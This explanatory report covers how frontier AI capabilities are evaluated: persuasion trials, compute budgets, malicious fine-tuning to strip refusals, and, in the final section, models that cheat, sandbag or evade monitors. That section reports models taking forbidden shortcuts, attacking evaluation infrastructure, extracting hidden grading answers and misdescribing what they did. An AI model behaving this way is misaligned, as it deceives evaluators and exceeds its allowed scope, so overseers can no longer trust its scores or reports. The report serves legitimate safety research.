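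The case for the safeguards was weaker in some respects, however. OpenAI found that resistance to jailbreaks had fallen in GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, so it adjusted what both models refuse. Mowshowitz thinks this only partly fixed the problem. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its written reasoning. Developers have to make the case for safeguards again for every model, because a new model can lack protections that the last one had.

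Critical capability had also spread down OpenAI's product range. On 22 September, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Sol, its lower-cost model, as High. Eight weeks later, it rated GPT-6.2 Sol as Critical. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes GPT-6.2 Sol as the company's "go-to model for everyday work".

The framework has no cyber threshold above Critical. A later model that broke into hardened systems in minutes instead of hours would get the same rating as Astra, so OpenAI could not tell from the rating that the safeguards it accepted in September were no longer enough.

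## Persuasion: large experiments without an agreed danger threshold

OpenAI's framework sets two thresholds for cyber security and none for persuasion, even though persuasion has been tested in large trials. These trials are much easier to run than laboratory trials because people can take part online in a few minutes, and the largest had about 500 times as many participants as Active Site's trial. They measure changes of opinion well, but developers and researchers haven't agreed how much change would be dangerous or how it would lead to severe harm, so they can't say which result should delay a launch.

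### How a persuasion trial works

In a typical trial, people rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talk to a model that tries to change their mind, and then rate their agreement again. A control group has no persuasive conversation, since some people would change their answer anyway. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings. If people who talked to the model average 58 and the control group averages 49, the effect is nine points. That could happen because everyone moved a little or because a few people changed their minds completely.

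The control group determines what the trial measures. If its members see no persuasion, the trial measures the model's whole effect. If they read one-sided material, the trial measures how much the model adds to an older method, which is closer to uplift. Either way, people who have just heard an argument may give the answer they think the researchers want.

Trials need many participants because models' effects differ by only a few points, while people's opinions differ a lot. Suppose individual answers have a standard deviation of 25 points and two models' effects differ by one point. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers need 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25², or about 9,800 people per model. Taking each person's first answer into account reduces this to about 3,500 if first and final answers have a correlation of 0.8.

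Answers given straight after a conversation are also a limited measure of real influence. Some researchers contact participants again weeks later to see how much of the change in their views has lasted. Others test behaviour, for example by asking people to sign a petition or give up part of their payment.

### The AISI-led study of political persuasion

The largest trial appeared in *Science* in December 2025. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments, run from December 2024 to May 2025, in which 76,977 UK adults discussed 707 political issues with 19 models. The models ranged from small open-weight ones to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, then among the most capable. The researchers chose a politically balanced set of issues and told each model which position to argue for. Participants could stop after two turns and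 still get their fee, but on average stayed for seven turns and nine minutes.

The average effect was 9.4 points. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than when it wrote a 200-word message. One month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of the conversations remained. The published figures imply an initial effect of about ten points, so roughly four points lasted. That is a lot for one short conversation, although in a real campaign people would also hear from the other side.

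Hackenburg and colleagues mainly wanted to know what makes a model more persuasive. The table gives the gain from each change, in points on the 100-point scale.

| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.5 |
| Extra training for persuasion (open-weight models) | 2.3 |
| Most persuasive prompt instead of a basic one | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing used in training | 1.6 |
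| Information about the individual participant | 0.4 |

In relative terms, extra training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and prompting up to 27%. Personalisation, a common worry about AI persuasion, added little. The figure for computing power is less certain for the leading models. When the researchers gave models of different sizes the same later training, the larger ones were clearly more persuasive. Among models that companies had each trained in their own way, the estimated gain was 0.3 points, with an interval from −1.2 to 1.9, so it is unclear whether size helped.

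These results suggest that a launch review is a poor way to assess persuasion. The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size but differed in their later training, and the difference in their persuasiveness was larger than the gain expected from training a model with a hundred times as much computing. An update to a released model can therefore increase persuasiveness more than a new, much bigger model would. Extra training also made an open-weight model with eight billion parameters at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. A developer that tests only its most capable model, and only before launch, would miss both changes.

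The study also found that models were most persuasive when they packed the conversation with factual claims, but a larger share of those claims were then wrong. With the most persuasive prompt, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. The researchers used a model to check 466,769 claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84).

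They then estimated that a system designed for maximum persuasion would move opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. Such a system would make about 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. The average was about six claims, 16% of them inaccurate. Someone talking to the most persuasive system would therefore hear six or seven inaccurate claims instead of about one.

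The false claims don't seem to be why people changed their minds. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Inaccuracy looks more like a side effect of making so many claims, so testing a model's honesty would be a poor substitute for testing its persuasiveness.

### Google DeepMind's tests of behaviour

Google DeepMind's researchers study manipulation, which they treat as a harmful kind of persuasion. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) define it as influence that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting biases or misrepresenting facts. The paper explains the methods behind the manipulation results Google published with Gemini 3 Pro, so at least one company includes experiments with people in its safety testing.

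The paper covers nine experiments on public policy, investments and health supplements, with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Some participants talked to Gemini 3 Pro with a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics. Others talked to the same model with a hidden goal, but it was told not to deceive them or invent facts. The control group read cards that favoured one side. Afterwards, participants had a chance to act on their views.

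In public policy, people who talked to the model were more likely than the control group to change their beliefs and to sign a petition, but not significantly more likely to donate money. In finance, they were more likely to change their beliefs and to stake a bonus of about a dollar on their chosen investments, but not to ask for a professional adviser. In health, the model had no significant effect on behaviour. When it wasn't instructed to manipulate people, it strengthened their existing views less often than the cards did. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the health cards may have been unusually convincing because they were presented as reviews from a focus group. They also suggest that the model's safety training may have made it less engaging on health.

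Results in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a developer that tests only British or American participants can't assume its results hold for users elsewhere.

In the policy experiments, the model used manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its responses when instructed to manipulate people and in 8.8% when not, but the number of people who changed their beliefs or acted on them did not differ significantly. This complicates setting a threshold, because a limit on how often a model uses manipulative tactics would miss one that persuades people effectively without them, while a limit on how far it changes people's minds would also rule out persuasion by sound arguments.

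Researchers can also judge the size of an effect by comparing it with what campaigns already do. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes a trial of chatbots from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. On immigration, the researchers compared the chatbots with a video of a human advocate and with an unrelated video. The advocate's video lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while a conversation could last more than eight minutes, so any advantage for the chatbots could come from longer exposure rather than better arguments.

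### Simulated participants

Recruiting thousands of people for every new model takes time, so some evaluators use other language models as the audience. Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), had ten models try to reverse the attitudes of a simulated voter. It counted any shift in the intended direction as a success, and success rates ranged from 82% to 99%. In a separate vote-manipulation test, the rates ranged from 65% to 94%.

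These figures don't show how often the models would persuade people. Liu and colleagues attribute the high rates partly to the targets, because language models are trained to please users and give in easily. They then trained two target models to resist persuasion. Against the same eight persuaders, the average shift in opinion fell by 62% for one and 49% for the other. The score therefore depends heavily on how the evaluators build the simulated person.

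The rankings also change from one test to another. ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.8 had the lowest success rate at changing attitudes and the highest at changing votes. In the laboratory's earlier experiment with people, more capable models were generally more persuasive, but the simulated votes showed no clear relationship.

Simulated participants can also change how the persuader behaves. Akbulut and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often with simulated people than with real ones. Simulations could still help evaluators decide which models to test on people, if they first check that both kinds of test rank models similarly.

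### What OpenAI and Google decided

OpenAI tracked persuasion in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, and rated it on a four-level scale from low to critical. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025. By then its recent models had reached "medium", the second level, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025).

OpenAI said the framework covers only capabilities that meet five criteria. The risk must be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and the harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI decided that persuasion did not meet these criteria and that many of its risks needed society-wide solutions. The company would rely on its rules against political manipulation and campaigning, and on investigations of misuse.

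Persuasion fits the last criterion especially badly, because its effects usually build slowly and people can change their minds again. But OpenAI could have kept studying it as a "research category", its label for risks that did not yet meet all five criteria. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz objected strongly that persuasion had lost even that status. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a wider social and regulatory issue instead of a core risk.

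Google DeepMind (2025), by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September of that year. It was concerned that people could misuse models to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. The threshold remains exploratory in version 3.1 of the framework, and Google says it may change substantially. Google recommends only moderate security for a model that reaches the threshold, because the harm would develop more slowly than in other areas and society could defend itself.

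OpenAI has since had to address the subject again in a second framework, published in May 2026 to explain how it complies with rules in California and the European Union. The *Frontier Governance Framework* lists harmful manipulation, including election interference, as one of four systemic risks. It defines risk tiers for the other three but none for manipulation, and it argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. OpenAI's own approach is still based on the Preparedness Framework. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company was preparing a new version of the Preparedness Framework, which could revisit the question.

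OpenAI has a good argument for monitoring. An influence campaign involves many accounts and messages over weeks, a pattern that a developer can look for in real use but not in a test of single conversations. But monitoring detects a campaign only after it has begun, and it would not cover the small open-weight model that became as persuasive as GPT-4o after extra training.

### Why a threshold is hard to set

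Google has a threshold but hasn't put a number on it. To reach it, a model must change beliefs and behaviour "substantially" in a way that adds to expected harm "at severe scale". The average effect in the *Science* study, 9.4 points on a survey, might count as substantial, but it doesn't show that anyone came to harm.

Developers can describe the biological or cyber attack they fear and ask whether a model makes it more likely, but with persuasion there may be no such event. A campaign might shift opinion over months, alongside news, advertising and conversations with friends, so even afterwards researchers would struggle to say how much the model contributed. People would also disagree about whether the result was harmful. The same skill could help a model spread a false rumour or persuade someone to stop believing it.

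Small effects can matter if they reach enough people. Suppose one in 200 people who talk to a persuasive model changes their vote as a result. A campaign that reaches 10,000 people gains 50 votes, which will rarely matter. If it reaches four million, it gains 20,000, which could decide a close national election. The model would get the same test score in both cases, so a threshold for the model alone leaves out the number of people reached, which determines much of the harm.

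An effect of this size would also be very hard to detect. If half the control group votes for a candidate, a comparison of vote shares would need about 157,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a percentage point. Together, the two groups would be about four times the size of the *Science* study. Asking participants beforehand how they plan to vote would reduce the number needed, but a trial with a few hundred people before a launch could easily miss an effect large enough to change an election.

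Ethics also limits what researchers can test. Akbulut and colleagues could not justify causing real harm, so they invented the investment funds, supplements and charities and told participants the truth afterwards. The most that participants thought they could lose was a small bonus. Biology tests can use a harmless virus as a stand-in because producing it requires some of the same skills as producing a dangerous one, but there is much less reason to think that someone who risks a dollar on a model's advice would also risk their savings. The team left manipulation of especially vulnerable people and people who use chatbots for companionship to future studies.

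Finally, paid participants may not respond like a real audience. Hackenburg and colleagues found that long, fact-filled conversations were the most persuasive, but point out that few people may choose to have them with a chatbot outside a survey. If so, the trials overstate the danger. But a nine-minute conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot could understate the influence of one that some users talk to every day and may come to trust. A threshold based on these trials could therefore be too strict for one use of a model and too lenient for another.

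## How test budgets and tools change the capability a test finds

In the AISI-led persuasion study, changing a model's prompt or training made it considerably more persuasive. Scores in biological and cyber tests also depend on elicitation, which covers the instructions and tools a model gets, any further training for the task, and how much computing it may use in a run. The effect of the computing budget is the best documented, because AISI measured it across many models and tasks in 2026. *CT0* (2026), which presents a model for cyber security, says that a score on a common set of hacking exercises "measures the budget as much as the model" if the budget isn't stated.

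### One long attempt or many short ones

Test-time compute is the computing a model uses while it works on a task, usually measured in tokens. Evaluators can use it serially, on one long attempt in which the model explores, notices mistakes and fixes them, or in parallel, on several shorter attempts that each start afresh. When the record of a long attempt grows too long for the model to take in at once, the surrounding software replaces the earlier part with a summary.

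Parallel attempts help because one success may be all an attacker needs. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. An evaluator testing this model would expect to report 10% if they average the success rate across attempts, but about 65% if they count the task as solved when any of the ten attempts succeeds.

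This calculation is wrong if the 10% is an average over very different tasks. A model that always solves one task in ten and never solves the rest will still solve only 10% after ten attempts at each. Repeated attempts also help only if somebody can recognise a success. A model that guesses at random on a question with four options has a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten tries, but this is useless to a person who can't tell which answer is correct. Exploits are easier to check, because the attacker can run them.

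McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), all at AISI, compared the two approaches in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They used recorded runs of six models from Anthropic and OpenAI to estimate how often a model would solve a task in one long attempt, and how often it would solve it in at least one of ten attempts, each a tenth as long.

| Benchmark | One long attempt | Ten short attempts |
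|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 50% | 78% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 42% | 61% |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 66% | 72% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 67% | 70% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 63% | 65% |

Starting a problem again helps most when the model can answer it in one go. In programming and mathematics, the model has to do preliminary work, and a short attempt may end before it makes progress. On FrontierMath, ten attempts beat one only when the total budget reached nine or ten million tokens, though this result comes from only twelve problems. Newer models generally gained less from starting again than older ones because they made better use of a long attempt.

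### What larger budgets revealed

AISI started with cyber tasks, publishing *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* in March 2026. The paper was based on joint work with Irregular, the security company that later tested Astra. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular up to 1,000 turns, far more than usual. Older models improved with the extra budget, but those released in November 2025 improved more. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks, or about six of roughly 70, only when they had at least 10 million tokens, and some of these took up to 50 million. Tests with ordinary budgets would have recorded all of these tasks as beyond the models' ability.

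Success rates rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That is 25 points over 4.6 doublings, or just over five points per doubling. If the pattern continued, another 25 points would take 1.25 billion tokens. A larger budget can therefore move a model across a capability threshold, but each further gain takes many more tokens than the last.

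AISI's *More compute, more capability* later combined the cyber results with those from other fields and proposed that evaluators report capability as a curve of success rate against budget. If the curve is still rising when the test stops, the score is only a lower bound. If it has flattened, more tokens will probably not change the result, but better tools might. On the cyber tasks, McFadyen and colleagues found that all ten models they examined were still improving at 50 million tokens.

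The budget also changes a model's time horizon, the length of task that it completes 80% of the time. When AISI raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, one recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. At the frontier, the estimate rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is less certain than the others because the longest task in AISI's suite in May took 12 hours, so the figure is an extrapolation unless AISI has since added longer tasks.

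AISI also found that the trend for models released over the past year is about 60% steeper at the larger budget. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* gives doubling times of 40 to 50 days with 50 million tokens and 67 to 91 days with 2.5 million. Each trend is based on few models, so the exact figures could easily change. But it makes sense that the trend is steeper at the larger budget, because newer models gain more from the extra tokens.

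### Why a cap cuts off the longest tasks first

Setting the same limit of 2.5 million tokens for every task restricts long tasks more than short ones. AISI found that the tokens an agent needs rise roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take. The pattern held across 78 of AISI's own cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, even when counting only the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each task, so wasteful runs can't fully explain it. As a rough guide, an agent uses thousands of tokens on a one-minute task, millions on an hour's work, and billions on a week's work.

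The same cap is therefore ample for a ten-minute task but can stop a day-long one before the model has had a fair chance to finish. No model completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, with fewer than 30 million tokens. With a cap of 2.5 million, every model would have failed, including those capable of the whole attack. A recent model used up to a billion tokens on Epoch AI's MirrorCode, in which models rebuild existing programs, and made progress that would have taken an engineer weeks.

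Individual tasks vary a lot around this trend. GPT-5.5 needed a higher token limit for only one of AISI's six longest capture-the-flag tasks. The evidence also comes only from cyber security and software, and expert time is an imperfect measure of difficulty. Still, the errors caused by a low token limit are mostly underestimates of how long a task a model can handle.

### Where extra computing did not help

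To find out whether published tests are too short, McFadyen and colleagues compared their typical budgets with much larger ones. The larger budgets added about 12 percentage points on both FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, though the gains varied widely between models. They added only 1.3 points on TerminalBench and 0.3 on SWE-Bench Pro, two software benchmarks that already had generous budgets, up to about 16 million tokens for SWE-Bench Pro. Budget still mattered at lower levels, where AISI reports a gain of about 25% on these two benchmarks between 1 million and 10 million tokens.

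Raising HealthBench's token budget from its typical 16,000 to 10 million barely changed the score. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. A model can't check the medical answers in HealthBench this way. If that explanation is right, large token budgets should matter less for written biology questions than for cyber tasks, unless the model has tools that let it test its answers.

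Even within cyber security, more computing doesn't always help. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that larger budgets raised scores on Cybench, a set of attack exercises, but not meaningfully on a benchmark of defensive work. If this held generally, cheaper computing would help attackers more than defenders, but two benchmarks are too few to establish that.

### Tools, training and removed safeguards

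Evaluators can also improve a model's performance without giving it more tokens. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, published in 2025, lists the usual methods:

- prompts that encourage the model to plan or to break a task into parts
- tools such as a command line or internet access
- a scaffold, which is software that guides the model through repeated steps
- several candidate answers, from which the evaluator or the model picks the best
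- several copies of the model that criticise each other's work

AISI cites research in which such techniques improved performance by the same amount as training with five to twenty times more compute would have. The same kind of work produced GPT-4 Turbo's improvement in the Naptime project.

The protocol is a checklist that makes this work easier to repeat. Researchers choose a baseline and a type of analysis, run a pilot, and report both what worked and what didn't, so colleagues don't repeat failed experiments. AISI also uses elicitation to represent different attackers, since a person with little skill or money can't use every method on the list.

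An evaluator who keeps adjusting a prompt until the score rises may end up with one that works only on the questions used for the adjustments. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends using 70% to 80% of a test's items for adjustments and keeping the rest for the final result. This advice is sound but hard to follow with a small test. AISI had eight expert-level cyber tasks in its comparison set, so only about two would remain for the final score.

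METR (2024) advises that if a failure has nothing to do with the ability being tested, evaluators can fix the cause and rerun the test, or count the run as a success. If the failure reflects a real weakness, they should try to overcome it on practice tasks but not fix it in the final test. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) gives refusals, CAPTCHAs and infrastructure faults as examples of unrelated obstacles, which people can clear by hand in a small test but not across hundreds of tasks.

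Fine-tuning, which means training a model further, can reveal abilities that prompts do not. Hofstätter et al. (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, deliberately hid abilities in models and then tried to recover them. Prompts worked on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning worked on a programming task. They recommend fine-tuning wherever possible. An outside evaluator can fine-tune a model only if the developer provides access to its parameters or does the training for the evaluator.

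Finally, developers can test a "helpful-only" version of the model, trained not to refuse. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared the elicitation methods that eight developers had reported by November 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI mentioned helpful-only versions, and Google DeepMind described tools, scaffolds and repeated attempts. The institute found no mention of elicitation methods for the models it examined from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. If a developer reports a low score without describing its methods, readers can't tell whether the model lacked the capability or the test failed to find it.

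### OpenAI's worst-case test of an open-weight model

Test budgets and tools matter most for open-weight models, because anyone can continue the elicitation after release. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as they could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls this malicious fine-tuning. The researchers assumed an attacker with machine learning expertise, relevant data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, who could retrain the model but couldn't build one as good from scratch.

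The team first trained the model not to refuse unsafe prompts. Its refusal rate on them fell almost to zero, and it kept its general abilities. The team then trained one version further on biology, with a web browser, and another on security exercises.

The retrained biology version improved substantially on many tests, partly because it no longer refused. On one set of questions about biological threats, the model that OpenAI planned to release scored zero because it always refused, while the retrained version scored above the human expert baseline. It still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. Taking a majority vote among many copies of the model didn't help on the written biology questions the team tried.

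The cyber version barely improved. Removing refusals could not help, because the original model had never refused these tasks. It failed mostly because it managed its time badly, used tools poorly or stopped too early, and extra security training did little to fix these problems. None of the other methods the team tried added more than four percentage points. In the simulated networks, every model failed unless it got hints.

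Wallace and colleagues compared the retrained gpt-oss with o3, an OpenAI model that the company had already placed below its High thresholds. The retrained model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and lower on the rest. The two scored about the same in tests run with SecureBio. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the retrained model did not reach High in biology or cyber security. The findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

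This is much better evidence for an open release than a test of whether the model refuses dangerous requests. But Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have found the model's maximum capability, because their training data was limited and their tools were simple. The finding also reflects what OpenAI could do in August 2025. The parameters stay public while training methods and tools improve, so a later attacker may get more out of the same model than OpenAI did.

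### Which attacker's budget should a test assume?

The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires developers of general-purpose AI that sign it to at least match both the elicitation abilities of the attackers in their risk scenarios and the tools the model will have in normal use. It also requires that evaluators have adequate computing budgets and enough time, and suggests at least 20 business days for most risks. It doesn't set the budget in tokens or dollars, so each developer has to work out what its attackers could spend.

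Testing with a large token budget costs little for the cyber tasks that AISI and Irregular used. At the 50-million-token limit, AISI's average run cost about $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60. Five runs on each of 70 tasks would cost about $3,500. Cost is therefore a poor reason to test a frontier model only at a small budget, especially since evaluators can also use one set of long runs to see how the model would have done with less.

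Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If each attempt costs $10 and one in ten works, a success costs $100. This figure falls at first as the budget grows, then rises once the extra tokens go mostly to attempts that would fail anyway. AISI and Irregular suggest choosing the budget where the figure is lowest, to avoid overspending. The lowest figure is a good estimate of what an economical attacker would pay. However, a test at that budget could miss a rare success that needs a higher one, and a single working attack on an important system may be worth far more than the computing it takes.

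Any fixed test budget goes out of date as prices fall. On Zero Energy, the median cost of a successful run fell by about 60% between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released about eleven weeks later. Attackers can also make up for a weaker model by spending more. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the computing needs about 25 times (10^1.4) as much test-time computing to compensate. This trade-off is less favourable on long, hard tasks, where larger models get more out of each token.

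Token counts don't describe an attacker's resources very well. In *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), a benchmark for designing electronic circuits, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.75 on average with 11.2 million tokens per task, while GLM-5.3 scored 0.48 with 34.5 million. A budget in dollars or hours is easier to compare with what a criminal group or a state could spend.

Testers have good reason not to assume unlimited resources, because most attackers lack a developer's access and training team and have no grader to tell the model when it is right. In McFadyen and colleagues' tests on Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts raised the score by 25 percentage points when the model was told whether each answer was correct, but by only 9 when it wasn't. An attacker can get this feedback by running an exploit, but not from a written plan for growing a pathogen.

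Repeated attempts can also expose an attacker. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per task to solve 75% of their professional-level security exercises. That may be practical for someone privately searching published code for flaws, but it would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system. Taking the best of many runs or models also favors lucky results. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) found that this can make estimates too optimistic unless researchers correct for noise. Developers who based every decision on the most extreme result would restrict legitimate users because of attacks that nobody could realistically carry out.

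These objections affect which part of the curve should decide a release, but they don't justify stopping measurement early. The low end shows what people with few resources could do, and the high end shows what a state could do now and what others may be able to afford later. In the conference talk *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Brown proposes that companies' preparedness frameworks account for realistic high-compute use. AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget" by checking when more compute no longer lets a model complete harder tasks.

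A developer could set a budget for each threat scenario and add a margin to allow for prices falling before the next test. The margin can be fairly small for a model that stays on the developer's own servers. For an open-weight model, the margin has to cover every year in which people might still use the model, and the scenario should assume that the attacker can retrain it.

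## Models that cheat, hold back or recognise a test

A larger token budget or a better tool helps a model that attempts the task as the evaluators set it, but models don't always do that. A model may take a forbidden shortcut, which can raise its score without showing the ability the test is meant to measure. It may also perform below its true ability (sandbagging), which makes the score too low. A model that recognises a test (evaluation awareness) could do more or less of either, so its scores are harder to interpret.

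### How often models cheated in AISI's cyber tests

In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported how five models behaved on its capture-the-flag tasks. AISI counts an action as cheating if it is outside the task's scope or breaks explicit rules, and the model takes it to reach the goal by a shortcut the task shouldn't permit. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive. Because the tasks themselves involve hacking, whether an attack counts as cheating often depends on its target. Models are supposed to attack the machine that holds the flag, but it is cheating to attack the one that runs the test. AISI did not prompt the models to cheat.

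A second language model, used as a monitor, read the full record of each run and labelled the run and its individual actions. AISI revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then checked it against cases of cheating that people had found by hand. The monitor may still miss some cases, so AISI treats the rates as lower bounds. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives the figures, based on 475 runs per model.

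| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

Each figure has a margin of error of about three points if the runs are independent. The gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is probably real, but the order of the three OpenAI models could easily be due to chance. AISI saw no clear link between how capable a model is and how often it cheats, and thinks the rate depends heavily on how a developer trains its models.

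Many of these attempts may have failed. Even if every detected attempt by GPT-5.4 had succeeded and AISI had counted it, the model's average score would have been at most 14 points too high. AISI also has people read the transcripts behind the capability results it publishes, and as far as it knows, none of those results include successful cheating, though reviewers can catch only the cheating they recognise. This checking takes time, and AISI worries that evaluators under pressure to work quickly won't be able to do it properly.

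Asking the model whether it cheated would take less work, but AISI found this unreliable. Models did not consistently acknowledge what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules. Reading the models' written reasoning was not enough either, because it often didn't mention the forbidden action. Opus 4.7 decides how much reasoning to write, and it rarely wrote any for the forbidden action. In other cases, a model considered whether a step would be cheating and then took it anyway.

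AISI had misconfigured one task so that it was impossible to solve. The model kept trying, and eventually wrote and ran code on an outside internet service in an attempt to reach AISI's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage. AISI says the attempt could have succeeded if those systems had been less secure.

OpenAI has since tested how models behave when they can't find a legitimate solution. It took some of the hardest ExploitGym problems and planted a second flag in the software around the test, outside the assigned task. At maximum reasoning effort and without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted flag in 55.4% of runs. GPT-6 Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem in 1.3% of runs. Sol's rate is much higher than the 12.6% AISI found. The two tests define cheating differently, but the gap suggests that models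 cheat most on tasks they can't otherwise solve. Evaluators need those same tasks to find the limit of a model's ability.

### Three time horizons for one model

METR (2026) ran into this problem in June when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR bases its time horizons on a 50% success rate, while AISI uses 80%.

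METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model got information about the hidden tests that would grade its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR's estimate of Sol's time horizon depended almost entirely on how it counted such runs.

| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
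|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on five and fails two. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 60% (three out of five) if the evaluators drop the runs with cheating. The first figure puts tasks of this length beyond the model's 50% horizon, and the other two put them within it. METR's suite has few long tasks, so a few runs can have this effect. The two higher horizon estimates are also extrapolations, because they are far longer than any task in the suite.

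METR usually counts every run in which a model cheats as a failure. This method gives models the least credit, so it can underestimate a dangerous capability when the model could have done the task honestly, as is sometimes the case. Anthropic found evidence of this when it corrected Claude Opus 4.6's results on BrowseComp, a test of web research. An improved check flagged 11 questions that a team of agents had answered in unintended ways. When Anthropic removed the leaked answers and reran those questions, the agents still got eight right. The correction lowered the score only from 86.81% to 86.57%.

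Fixing the flaw and repeating the run is therefore better than any of the three ways of counting, if there is time. This can take several rounds, because the model may find another flaw. METR also notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how much a model cheats, so clearer rules may help.

METR doesn't regard any of its three numbers as a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other models and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This conclusion was probably right, but an outside test is supposed to provide evidence that doesn't come from the developer. METR had also signed a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI to approve its report. METR says that it changed no conclusions as a result, but that the public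 should not rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

METR was somewhat reassured that the model cheated openly. OpenAI had caught incidents in its own use of the model and told METR about them, which suggests that it would notice worse behaviour too. METR would worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. Astra's perfect record with the planted flag could mean that it learned not to cheat or that it learned to avoid detection. OpenAI says that it penalises cheating in training and that the record is some evidence that this training carried over to a new situation, but it warns that the test covered only two planted services. According to METR, telling these explanations apart requires deep access to a developer's internal systems, which an ordinary test before release doesn't provide.

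### A contest to find models that hold back

Cheating leaves traces that a reviewer can look for, but a model that sandbags may just give a wrong answer, as a weaker model would. Taylor, Black and colleagues tested whether evaluators could tell a sandbagging model from a weaker one in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (December 2025). Most of the researchers were at AISI, and the others were at Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI.

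Sandbagging can also result from how a model is trained, without the model planning it. Training meant to remove a dangerous ability may only hide it. Training a model not to refuse may teach it to give poor answers instead. A developer could also train a model to fail safety tests on purpose.

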